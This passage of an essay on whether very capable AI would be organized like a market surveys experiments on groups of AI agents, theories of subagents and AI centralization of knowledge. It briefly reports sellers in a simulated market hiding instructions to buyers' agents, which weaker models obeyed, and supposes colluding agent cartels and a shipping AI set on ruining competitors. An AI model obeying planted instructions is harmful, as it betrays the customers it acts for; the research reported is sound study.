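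The simplest reason to expect the group route to work is the number of AIs that could be run. Suppose individual AIs stopped improving at about human level while computing power kept growing and getting cheaper. Developers could then run millions of them, each faster than a person, without spending decades raising and educating them. Genewein and colleagues think this might be enough for superhuman organizations, but they don't know what share of problems this holds for. Extra copies would help little with problems whose steps must be done one after another. Copies that learned everything from human writing might also share its gaps and be unable to form concepts that no human has had.

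Specialization could improve a group more than adding members would, because it frees resources that the group can invest in more specialization. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to grow his own food. But the specialists in today's AI groups are often the same general model with different instructions, and Genewein and colleagues think these groups often gain from working in parallel rather than from real specialization. If that stays true, Hayek's reason for trade will be weaker among AIs than among people, because two copies of a model know nearly the same things and can share everything they have learned separately.

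The same paper treats millions of instances acting together as a single superintelligence if they outperform the very large groups of experts in its definition. By that standard, Drexler's full set of services could also qualify. Whether people would call it a mind or a market would probably depend on who owned the services and whether any of them could refuse a job.

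## Do groups of AI agents outperform single agents in experiments?

Researchers can run experiments on groups of AI agents that nobody can run on a civilization. An agent in these experiments is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as web search and choosing each step based on earlier results. Because an agent is easy to copy, a researcher can give the same problem to one agent and to a group of four and compare the results.

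A group can beat its best member without being well organized. Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of puzzle 30% of the time, and anyone can easily check an answer. If five agents work separately and their results are independent, at least one will succeed 83% of the time. But a single agent that made five independent attempts would do equally well. So the group would pass the best-member test, which requires it to outperform each of its members, but not the equal-compute test, which requires it to outperform one agent that uses as much computing power as the whole group.

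### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, objected that earlier comparisons had given groups and single agents different instructions, tools or computing budgets. They tried to hold these fixed across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group, each of up to four agents. In a group of separate workers, the agents never communicated, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In a group of equals, the agents debated until they agreed. In a led group, one agent assigned the work and checked the results. A mixed group also had a leader, but the other agents could talk to each other.

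The table gives average success rates.

| Task | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (led) | about 55% (separate) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (equals) | about 21% (separate) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (equals) | about 56% (separate) |
| Running commands on a computer | 34.4% | 35.0% (separate) | 27.8% (led) |
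| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (mixed) | 44.4% (separate) |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (mixed) | 17.0% (separate) |

Averaged over all six tasks, groups did almost as well as single agents. They did far better at financial analysis and far worse at Minecraft, a game in which players build things from blocks. Kim and colleagues read the agents' records to find out why. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall. A group with a leader assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could see the inventory.

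Financial analysis was different because the work could be divided. One agent read news about regulation, another read the company's official filings, and a third looked at the effects on the company's operations. The leader then combined their findings. A single agent had to go through the same sources one after another and didn't cover enough of them.

Amdahl's formula predicts that extra workers can't speed up a chain of dependent steps. In Minecraft, extra agents also made the result worse, because the agents' messages and reasoning had to share a fixed budget.

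This experiment approximates the equal-compute test. Kim and colleagues gave groups and single agents the same total number of steps, but the groups used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. The extra compute favoured the groups, so their losses are more convincing than their gain in financial analysis.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of a task set. Coordination takes as much work as before, but there is less room for improvement. If this is right, groups will lose their advantage on today's tasks as models improve, and will keep it only on tasks that are still too hard for one agent. But six kinds of task are too few to be confident about the threshold. A single agent completed only 34% of the command-line tasks, well below the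 threshold, yet groups did almost no better.

### How mistakes spread

In the same experiments, Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work mistakes caused as they passed through a group of agents. Mistakes caused 17.2 times as much extra work for separate workers as for a single agent, 7.8 times as much for equals, 5.1 for mixed groups and 4.4 for led groups. A leader can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, but nobody compares the answers of separate workers.

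These multiples overstate how much more often the groups failed. Kim and colleagues derived them from the amount of text the agents produced, but the groups' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. Once they allowed for other features of the groups, the spread of errors was no longer a statistically significant predictor of performance. They attribute the differences mainly to wasted effort. The separate workers were also an unusually weak kind of group, since they lacked even a simple vote, which might have removed some of their mistakes.

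*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that the performance of groups made of copies of one model first rises with the number of agents and then falls. In small groups the agents correct each other, but in larger ones they mostly repeat or contradict each other. The number of tokens also grows with the square of the number of agents. If every agent reads every other agent's message, four agents read 12 messages a round and eight agents read 56. On abstract algebra and formal logic, the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B fell by about 27% between one agent and eight. The results on factual questions were less clear-cut, because the greater variety of knowledge in larger groups sometimes made up part of the early losses.

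*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of written skills can come close to the performance of a small team of specialist agents while using far fewer tokens. This stops working when the library gets too large, mainly because the agent confuses similar skills, though sorting the skills into a hierarchy helps. Some groups of AI specialists may therefore be using extra tokens just to give one model several sets of instructions.

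### Agents that pay each other

None of these groups used prices. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a market could organize agents without a leader. They cite Hayek's 1945 essay and adapted a design by Eric Baum, who in the 1990s built a "Hayek machine" in which very simple programs competed for the right to act.

In Economy of Minds, every agent is the same language model with different written instructions, which tell it when to wake up and what to do. Each agent also has a fixed bid and some money. At each step, the agents whose wake-up conditions fit the situation enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it, or to the house if it is the first to act. If the group solves the problem, the last agent to act collects the reward.

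Suppose a planner, an executor and a verifier solve a maths problem worth 10, with bids of 2, 5 and 7.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 to the house | 5 from the executor | 3 |
| Executor | 5 to the planner | 7 from the verifier | 2 |
| Verifier | 7 to the executor | 10 as the reward | 3 |

The planner profits without collecting any of the reward, because the executor pays to continue from the state in which the planner left the problem. If the answer is wrong, the verifier gets no reward and loses 7, even if the executor made the mistake. Over many problems, verifiers that wake up for bad work go broke, leaving only those that wake up for good work. Then nobody will pay executors that produce bad work.

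Agents also pay rent every so often, and new agents replace those that run out of money. Some of the new agents are slightly altered copies of the richest agent, and others have instructions meant to correct a bankrupt agent's mistakes. A new agent bids slightly more than its best competitor, so it wins the first auction it enters and is tested at least once. Its bid never changes. An agent that bids more than its work is worth goes bankrupt, so the survivors' bids should gradually approach the value of their work. Qi and colleagues prove this, but their proof assumes that similar situations keep recurring and that good new agents keep arriving.

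The experiments tested the system on five kinds of task with deliberately limited agents. In maths, each agent could write only short answers, and in financial research, each could use only one of four tools. These limits make it easy for the group to beat its best member, so the more useful comparison is with a single agent that has every tool and none of these limits.

In maths, agents based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 15.9% before training. After training, they averaged 43.9% across runs, below the 51.9% of a complete agent, though their best run reached 57.0%. In financial research, the system scored 60%, against 45% for a complete agent and 50% for a self-improving agent. With only 20 test questions, the gap between 50% and 60% is two questions, and the system averaged 52.5% in a later comparison. On expert-level science questions, it averaged 8.5%, against 1.8% for the self-improving agent.

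The other two results are stronger. When the task was to fit the calculations of an image-recognition program onto a chip, the system's designs scored about 9% better than a single agent's on a combined measure of energy use and delay. The Cloudcast task is to write a program that moves data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. The system reached an average cost of 673 after 30 rounds, whereas a single coding agent reached 930 after revising its program for 300 rounds. This is the closest Qi and colleagues come to an equal-compute test, but several agents act in each of the system's rounds, so it isn't clear which side used more computing power.

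Trade may also account for only a small part of the improvement. Qi and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and tested it on financial research tasks. The average score fell from 52.5% to 26% without new agents that learned from failed ones, and to 33.5% without copies of successful agents. Removing the auction lowered it only to 48%, a difference of less than one question. Most of the benefit seems to come from replacing bad agents and copying good ones, which a manager could also do.

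The prices are much cruder than Hayek's. In his tin market, a firm buys less when the price rises, but an agent in Economy of Minds can't change its bid. Qi and colleagues tried other ways of setting bids, including having the language model choose them, and fixed bids worked best. Baum had found that adjustable bids could produce speculative bubbles. Qi and colleagues also switched off all payments during the final tests and used the auction only to decide which agent acted next.

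Qi and colleagues tested whether one agent could take over the market. When they added an agent with all four financial tools, it multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single copy, while some kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight copies. This is mildly encouraging for advocates of a decentralized order. But the generalist was the same model as its competitors, with more tools and longer instructions, so the result is little evidence of how a much more capable agent would fare. Qi and colleagues also point out that bankruptcy doesn't remove a group of colluding agents that is profitable as a whole, and that such a cartel could become a monopoly.

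### Buyers and sellers

In Economy of Minds, all the agents work towards one score. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that act for different people. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a building contractor, and other agents represented the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Knowledge was dispersed, since a customer's agent didn't know the menus and prices, and a restaurant's agent didn't know the customer's budget or tastes.

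Bansal and colleagues measured how well customers did. Suppose a customer wants a dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and values the meal at $24. If her agent buys it for $10, she gains $14. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the meal is worth nothing to her by this measure, and she loses the $10.

The benchmark was an ideal result in which every customer gets the cheapest offer that meets all her requirements. Two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came very close to it, but only when a perfect search engine gave each agent the three best-matching businesses. When the agents had to search for themselves, the stronger models still did better than choosing at random among restaurants that served the right dishes, but they fell well short of the ideal. The agents were good at asking businesses about prices and facilities. Finding out whom to ask was harder, and the perfect search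 engine could do it because it had access to everyone's information.

When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better.

Depending on the model and the market, the agents also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and they almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If the fastest seller wins, sellers have more reason to reply quickly than to charge less or offer better food, which undermines price competition. The right to refuse an offer also does little for customers whose agents accept the first one without waiting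 to compare it with others.

Some businesses in the experiment cheated, for example by inventing awards and reviews or by hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. The weaker models often fell for this, and in some cases the cheating businesses received all the payments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every trick, although in some markets it took the first offer every time. The cheating businesses used fixed text that they couldn't adapt to the customer, so the results don't show how the same models would cope with a seller cleverer than they were.

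Bansal and colleagues suspect that some of these problems come from their market's design and the limits of their agents, rather than from agent markets in general. Their agents also couldn't learn from experience. In a real market, customers might stop using an agent that regularly overpaid.

### A society of two million agents

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which post, comment and vote on one another's posts. It has more than two million of them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, used it to find out whether scale alone makes a group intelligent. Their criterion is the best-member test, which they write as

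*g*(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, *I*) > max *f*ᵢ(*x*).

Here *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how well agent *i* does on problem *x* alone, and *g* is how well the group does when its members interact according to *I*. Adding members or improving them isn't enough if they never read each other's work.

Li and colleagues created accounts that looked like ordinary Moltbook agents and used them to post three kinds of problem. The hardest were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of academic questions. Other agents ignored 98.4% of these posts. Of the 35 threads that got comments, a commenter gave the right answer in four, and the thread as a whole settled on the right answer in three. Working alone on the same 35 questions, GPT-5.2 got five right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven.

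Li and colleagues then tested whether the discussions contained useful hints by giving them, without any explicit answers, to nine models. Three models did better than before, five did worse and one did the same. That isn't surprising, since about three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

The second kind of problem was school arithmetic, with the necessary facts spread over comments by different agents. Of 103 posts, 93 got no reply. The other posts got 12 replies with attempted solutions, 11 of which were right. The third kind only required agents to continue a sequence of numbers, but 35 of 50 posts got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies were correct.

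So the agents could combine scattered facts when they tried, but they mostly didn't. Defenders of markets can reasonably say they would expect this, because no agent on Moltbook earned anything by answering. The experiment is good evidence that size and freedom to interact aren't enough to make agents combine what they know, but it doesn't test a society in which agents pay for help.

### One model arguing with itself

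Only a month earlier, an essay had cited Moltbook as an early glimpse of a future in which billions of human and artificial minds interact. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of a single godlike machine mind "almost certainly wrong" in its most basic assumption. They argue that intelligence has always been social, and that earlier leaps came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't need to understand what the accounting system did for the economy. They expect further progress to come from mixed societies of people and AI agents, in which roles and institutions matter more than the character of any one agent.

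Part of their evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, a 2026 study that Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on. It examines models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. As Evans and colleagues summarize it, this reasoning contains something like a conversation, in which different points of view argue, question and check each other. When the researchers encouraged this conversational style, the models did better on hard problems, which suggests that the style contributes to their accuracy. Training that rewarded models only for correct answers also made their reasoning more conversational.

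If these findings hold up, they are good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but not evidence of a society in the sense that matters for voluntary exchange. All the voices come from one model writing one text. Each can see everything the others have written, none owns anything, and none can refuse to take part. By Kim and colleagues' definition, this is a single agent.

The study may even weaken the case for a network of separate agents. If a single model can get the benefits of debate by writing out both sides, it doesn't have to compress its thoughts into messages for other agents. Evans and colleagues would probably reply that a transcript of one conversation is a poor substitute for an organization, with its hierarchy and division of labour. They want researchers to build systems that hold several debates at once and use what social scientists know about teams. That may work,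 but they don't test it in the essay.

### Where groups win

Groups of agents do best when the work divides into parts that they can do at the same time and somebody can combine the results, as with the financial reports. They usually do worse than one agent when each step depends on the last, and they add little when one agent can already do about half the tasks. Stronger agents may do well enough alone on many tasks where groups help today.

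It helps if an agent checks the others' work before they build on it, and if the group drops members that do badly. There is less evidence that prices help. In financial analysis, groups with a leader and groups of equals did about equally well, at 63.1% and 60.9%, and neither used prices. In Economy of Minds, the auction mattered much less than replacing failed agents. These results support the division of labour, which a firm can organize as well as a market can. They support the capability claim less strongly, because they don't show that exchange makes much difference.

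But the experiments are not a fair test of that claim, because none of them compares agents that trade with a single agent that uses the same number of tokens. Most of the groups were also copies of one model, so they had little private knowledge to exchange. The restaurant market and the arithmetic problems on Moltbook did divide knowledge among agents, who could combine the pieces when they made the effort. But the buyers talked to too few sellers and accepted offers too soon, and most Moltbook agents never replied.

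Better rules might fix both problems. A marketplace could make buyers wait for several offers, and a social network could pay for useful answers. But somebody would have to design those rules, whereas Hayek's extended order is supposed to grow without a designer.

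## Must a very large AI system be decentralized inside?

A large enough single AI system might have to work like a group. Some defenders of decentralization apply Hayek's reasoning to the inside of a machine. They argue that no part of a very large system could hold everything the system knows, so the parts would have to make most of the decisions. They conclude that a singleton would itself be a society, so nobody can really replace civilization with one mind.

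How much this helps their case depends on what "decentralized" means. If one AI runs a shipping company from a hundred data centres, one of them in Singapore, the word could describe any of four features.

| Feature | What it would mean at the Singapore site |
|---|---|
| Distributed computation | Its processors do part of the work of planning routes. |
| Delegated decisions | It reroutes a ship without asking any other site. |
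| Separate goals | It steers business to Singapore even when this costs the company money. |
| Separate property and a right to leave | It owns its computers, keeps what it earns, and can stop working for the company. |

The parts of a system can make local decisions without having separate goals, and they can have separate goals without having a right to leave. Conscripts, for example, may want to go home, but the army won't let them. The voluntarist case requires both separate goals and a right to leave, because it relies on parties who want different things and can refuse each other.

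### The speed of light

Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The farthest point on Earth is 20,000 kilometres away, so a message takes about 0.1 seconds to get there. In that time a 1 GHz chip, which runs a billion cycles a second, completes 100 million. Even over one kilometre, a message takes about 5 microseconds, or 5,000 cycles. Better cables wouldn't shorten the delay much, since a signal that went straight through the Earth at the full speed of light would still take 0.04 seconds.

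A processor that had to query a controller on the other side of the world before each step would wait 200 million cycles for every reply. So a worldwide system has to compute in many places at once, and each site has to make its fastest decisions itself.

But most decisions take far more than one cycle. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second would write only 20 during a message's round trip, so one site could direct today's models all over the world without losing much time. The delay would matter more to a machine that thought a million times as fast as a person, for which waiting 0.1 seconds would be like waiting 28 hours. But some decisions can wait 28 hours, and people have run organizations with much slower messages. Spain governed the Philippines when a letter from Madrid could take more than a year to reach Manila.

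Spanish officials overseas would say "I obey but do not comply" about orders that didn't suit local conditions. Distance gave them room to pursue interests they already had as separate people with separate careers. Copies of one program could start with the same goal. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of teams, which are groups whose members know different things but share one payoff. The members of such a team often do best by deciding separately, each following a rule that serves the whole team. The Singapore site could follow a rule like "reroute any ship that would otherwise arrive two days late" and still have only goals that the company shares.

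Copies of an AI might still diverge if each kept learning from its own work. On Earth, engineers could compare them every day and replace any that had changed too much. This would be harder for a system spread across several stars, because a radio message takes more than eight years to reach even the star nearest the Sun and return. Distance is therefore a better argument for separate goals between stars than within a single planet.

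### Why firms exist

Large companies are also a problem for the idea that large-scale coordination requires trade. Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why, if prices coordinate production so well, so many people work under a manager's instructions. He answered that using a market has transaction costs, and a firm saves some of them by giving instructions. But managers direct resources less well as they take on more, so a firm tends to grow until organizing one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

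Miller and Drexler's phrase "islands of central direction in a sea of trade" comes from applying Coase's theory of the firm to software. In *Markets and Computation*, they expect the size of a job to determine whether a system handles it by central direction or by trade, because part of a transaction's overhead is the same whatever its size.

| Arrangement | Overhead per job | Waste avoided, as a share of the job's value |
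|---|---|---|
| Instructions | none | none |
| Posted internal price | 5 cents | 4% |
| Negotiated price | 50 cents | 10% |

Instructions are best for jobs worth less than $1.25, because a posted price would cost more than it saved. Posted prices are best between $1.25 and $7.50, and negotiation is best above that.

Suppose the parts are copies of one AI, which can exchange messages almost for free. If the overheads fell to a tenth, the thresholds would too, and negotiation would be worthwhile for any job worth more than 75 cents. But cheap messages would also help a central planner learn what each copy knows, so prices would avoid less waste. If the waste avoided also fell to a tenth, the thresholds would return to $1.25 and $7.50. Coase made the same point about inventions in general. Most change both the cost of organizing a firm and the cost of using the market, so an invention could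 make firms larger or smaller.

Trust among copies more clearly favours central direction. Contracts protect the parties from each other, and managers spend much of their time checking and motivating employees. Copies with the same goal would need few contracts and little checking or motivating, so a firm made of them could probably grow much larger than a firm of people. But this assumes that the copies share a goal and that an outsider can't impersonate one of them. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) raise open questions for economists, including how AI agents will shape markets and organizations.

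Even a system that used prices for everything might contain no separate owners. Miller and Drexler point out that if the user of an agoric system also owns the machine and all the programs that charge royalties, the money just circulates inside the system. This circulation uses some computing power and, they hope, produces information that helps coordinate the work. If one company bought all three firms in the tin example, A, B and C, it could charge its new divisions $6 a ton, and the tin would go to the same places as before. But all the profit would belong to the company, and no division could sell its business and leave.

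Miller and Drexler see no moral argument for protecting the freedom or dignity of simple programs, and would let them make decisions only because the results serve everyone else. That seems right for a program that stores a table of materials, but it means the case for internal markets rests on efficiency rather than rights.

### Minds as committees

Some theories of mind suggest that parts of a capable system would have goals of their own, whatever its owner intended. Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes a child playing with blocks. One process in the child's mind, Builder, stacks the blocks, and another, Wrecker, knocks them down. If they conflict for too long, the larger process that contains them, Play, weakens, and hunger or sleepiness takes over. These processes compete, but they are too simple to make anything like a contract.

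John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a committee whose members have their own utility functions and can each veto any change. He was thinking partly of financial markets, where, as *Selection processes for subagents* explains, traders accept only deals that leave them no worse off by their own standards. The outcome therefore depends on who was rich at the start, and in general no single utility function explains what the market does. Yet nobody can drain money from such a market by leading it through a cycle of trades. Wentworth concluded that a committee might be a better model of a mind than a single utility function.

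He later withdrew part of this argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell. Their example is two friends, John and David, who have to share a pizza and value the toppings differently.

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

When two friends, John and David, have a mushroom pizza, John vetoes a swap to anchovy. When they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Treating the vetoes as ties doesn't work, because anchovy would then be equal to both mushroom and pepperoni, which would make those two equal to each other. So no utility function describes the pair's choices.

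The vetoes also leave both friends worse off on average. Suppose they have mushroom on half of all evenings and can swap it for anchovy, and have anchovy on the other half and can swap it for pepperoni. If they refuse every swap, John's average is 1.5 and David's is 2. If each gives up his veto, they accept both swaps, and the averages rise to 2 and 2.5. They eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom. Together they now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, as a single agent might.

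When one kind of offer is more common than the other, the friends can hold a lottery before any offers arrive to decide whether each veto lapses, setting the odds so that the amount of anchovy stays the same. Wentworth credits the argument to Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, who wrote up a version of their debate in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. If Soares is right, a mind that started as a committee would have a reason to give itself a single goal.

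Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses. The friends have to agree about which offers are likely, and they have to plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the conclusion because the argument covers only one way of choosing when preferences have gaps, which is to veto any swap that some member dislikes. An agent could instead take either of two options it can't rank, as long as it never accepts anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This avoids the losses without filling the gaps. But an agent that follows this rule is a single agent, and gaps in its preferences aren't evidence of a society inside it.

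### Do goals bargain with each other?

Ngo's more ambitious theory, in *Coalitional agency* (2024), treats an agent's goals as subagents that protect themselves and understand their situation. The agent also wants to make its goals more consistent as it learns, and the existing goals bargain over how. For example, a medieval Christian who wants to reach heaven might lose his faith and decide that he had really cared about avoiding torture. Ngo thinks goals formed early can keep some influence in this way, even after much cleverer ones appear.

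Ngo presents this as speculation and raises a difficult objection to it. Without outside enforcement, nothing obvious stops a later, cleverer version of the agent from breaking promises that an earlier version made. He tentatively answers that a version that breaks its predecessor's promises can expect its successors to break its own. He hopes that AIs will keep faith with humans for similar reasons, though he warns against wishful thinking. Jan Kulveit also finds layered agents important, but he argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that researchers still lack a good mathematical description of an agent composed of agents.

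Tsvi Benson-Tilsen criticizes this family of ideas in *The cosmopolitan-Leviathan enthymeme* (2023). He sets out an argument he has heard in several forms. According to this argument, a strong mind has to be creative, new understanding brings new goals, and the existing goals accept the new ones in exchange for the understanding that comes with them. On this view, such a mind would have no fixed goal and would resemble an open society.

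He objects that the argument treats goals as little people who can negotiate, make threats, enforce agreements and perhaps take over the whole mind. He thinks the argument fails either way, because new goals that aren't agents can't bargain, and if they are capable agents, the existing goals could probably learn whatever they know without giving them any control.

People do need each other in the way the argument describes. Benson-Tilsen attributes this to the fixed size of the human skull. Nobody can enlarge their own brain, so the main way to get powerful new ideas is to produce more people. If a few rulers could keep enlarging their own minds, they could be creative without sharing power. This seems the most important difference between a civilization and a machine that can be enlarged, although it assumes that an enlarged mind would keep working as a whole. If copying a mind always worked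 better than enlarging it, as it might where the speed of light limits communication, human civilization would be a better guide to very large AI systems.

### What trained models are like

Current AI systems distribute their computation, and some of their parts also make decisions. Many large language models contain blocks called experts and a router that chooses only a few of them to process each token. The experts do different work, but one training process adjusts them all to improve the same score, so it does not reward an expert for gains that come at the expense of the whole model's score.

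That doesn't rule out conflicting goals in the finished model. Training can reward a model for being helpful in some situations and cautious in others without teaching it how to weigh the two. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, uses "economic preference superposition" for a strong form of this inconsistency, in which an AI's choices in each context fit some ranking of the options but no single ranking fits its choices in every context.

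Suppose an AI buyer chooses twice between the same two suppliers. It picks the cheap one when the request mentions a budget review and the reliable one when the request mentions an audit. No single ranking of the suppliers fits both choices. Perrier grants that one can often rank combinations of supplier and context instead, but this doesn't help someone who needs to know what is good for the buyer, because another party may be able to change the context. For example, the cheap supplier could get the contract just by mentioning a budget review.

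The term comes from a finding that neural networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap. Perrier says that overlapping features don't imply overlapping preferences. He offers overlapping preferences as a hypothesis, and his paper contains theorems rather than experiments on trained models.

Researchers could test for the committee model's distinctive pattern by giving an AI model one of two outcomes and offering to exchange it for the other, then repeating the test the other way round. An AI model that refused both times might be behaving like John and David, especially if it also refused a slightly better offer. But it could also have learned from human writing to prefer whatever it already has. To show that it contained two subagents, researchers would have to find parts of it that pursued different goals across many tasks and affected its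 behaviour when altered separately. There is little evidence so far that current models contain such parts.

### The right to leave

Even if separate goals did appear inside a large system, its parts might be unable to leave. Ngo's example of a coalition is the United States, which has balanced the rights of the states against the benefits of central power since it was founded. The states still have their own laws, taxes and elections, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Texas v. White* (1869) that a state can't secede on its own authority. Texans who dislike a federal law can still sue or vote for someone who will repeal it.

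Perrier explains why internal prices might not make up for a missing right. The second welfare theorem in economics says that, if certain conditions hold, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. Perrier proves that prices and payments alone can't bring about an outcome that includes a right no quantity of goods could compensate for, and that some institution has to assign or protect that right. If the freedom to quit is a right of this kind, a generous internal budget can't replace it.

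Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton can defeat any internal threat to its supremacy, which is a serious problem for the idea that it would be a society in the voluntarist sense. It could allow many forms of organization within itself, as LessWrong's *Singleton* notes, but its parts would be free only with its permission. If they could leave with enough computers and weapons to resist the centre, it would no longer be a singleton.

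Decentralization inside the system also does little for people outside it. Having Singapore plan the route instead of New York gives the shipping company's customers no more power to refuse its terms. They need another shipping company for that. Some people who picture strong minds as coalitions expect them to keep humans around as trading partners, but Benson-Tilsen doubts it, because humans are unlikely to be the safest or most efficient partners a strong AI could find.

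A system of identical copies would also lack civilization's protection against a single bad goal, because that protection depends on members who want different things and hold each other back. If the shipping AI decided to ruin every competitor, its hundred sites could all start at once, and letting each site make its own decisions would only help them do it faster.

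## Does the knowledge argument survive machines that can gather and copy knowledge?

A very large AI system might leave most decisions to its own sites and still have no use for anyone outside it. Its need for outsiders would depend largely on whether it could learn what they know. Hayek thought nobody could gather such knowledge in one place, because much of it is local and soon out of date, people can't put some of it into words, and some of it doesn't exist until competition produces it.

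The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens these reasons and will shift decisions towards the centre. They write about AI that can do all the intellectual work people can, but they think the shift began decades ago with ordinary computers.

### Recording what people know

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see early evidence of centralization in American retailing. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to emphasize and when to hand out free samples. From 1987, Walmart linked its stores by satellite to its head office, where managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today.

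Walmart is decent evidence that cheap record-keeping lets firms grow, but it still buys from independent suppliers and loses customers to shops with better offers. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026), a theory of why capitalism persists, describes the inside of Walmart as a plan that outside prices keep in check. Centrally directed firms have grown, but they still operate within a market.

The people who know the facts also have to be willing to share them. Hayek's shipper made his living from knowing which steamers were half-empty, and would have lost it by publishing a list. Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that knowledge in a person's head gives that person bargaining power and a say in decisions, while digital knowledge is easy for others to own and concentrate. An employer can often record the work without the worker's agreement, but a rival firm usually can't, and a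 government may have to use force.

Tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words, looked like a firmer barrier. The philosopher Michael Polanyi's standard example was riding a bicycle. The economist Don Lavoie built on Polanyi in *National Economic Planning: What Is Left?* (1985), arguing that planners need know-how that producers couldn't report even if they were honest. If nobody can turn that know-how into data, faster computers don't help.

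This was a good argument against the computers of 1985. But a machine that learns from examples can learn from a record of the work itself, so it doesn't need a report. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support workers who used an AI assistant trained on past conversations. The workers solved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices gained most and the most experienced workers gained little, which suggests that the assistant passed on the best workers' habits without anyone writing them down. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), a firm can use such knowledge as widely as its computing power allows, whereas a human expert's time is limited.

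Polanyi and Lavoie showed that people can't report much of what they know, but they didn't show that a machine can't learn it by watching them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention physical skills and rare cases with little data as remaining limits. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026), on how knowledge workers share their expertise with AI, cites older research to support the point that other people may be unable to apply written expertise without its context. Better AI should weaken these limits, though probably not all at the same speed.

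Prices miss some local knowledge too. An engineer may notice that a way of temporarily storing data violates users' privacy, but as *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) points out, this doesn't raise any price. A central system that read the engineers' records might detect a problem that prices wouldn't reflect until it had done harm.

### Who should own the café?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model has two café managers and a headquarters. Each can make an effort in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify that effort. They then negotiate to divide the profit according to how much each party adds to the groups that could form. A manager who owns her café could run it alone if the talks failed, so she gets a larger share and has more reason to make the effort.

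The model compares this advantage with the gain from running the cafés together. Let λ be the number of times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters controls both cafés instead of one. Let α be the fraction of that effort's value, with one café and headquarters' help, that she could get on her own. Headquarters should own both cafés if

λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6. So if joint control doubles the value of effort, central ownership produces more.

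The result changes if each café is useless without knowledge that only its manager has. When headquarters bargains with the first manager, owning the second café adds nothing, because headquarters lacks the second manager's knowledge. The gain from joint control therefore no longer affects the comparison, and the managers should own their cafés. This is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version of Hayek's argument. If AI can copy the managers' knowledge, headquarters can own both the cafés and the knowledge, and the first result applies again.

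Headquarters also has limited attention. If it can handle only *K* of *N* cafés, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés, λ still at 2 and α still at 0.2, headquarters must be able to handle at least 61 of them to meet the condition. AI makes this easier by raising *K*.

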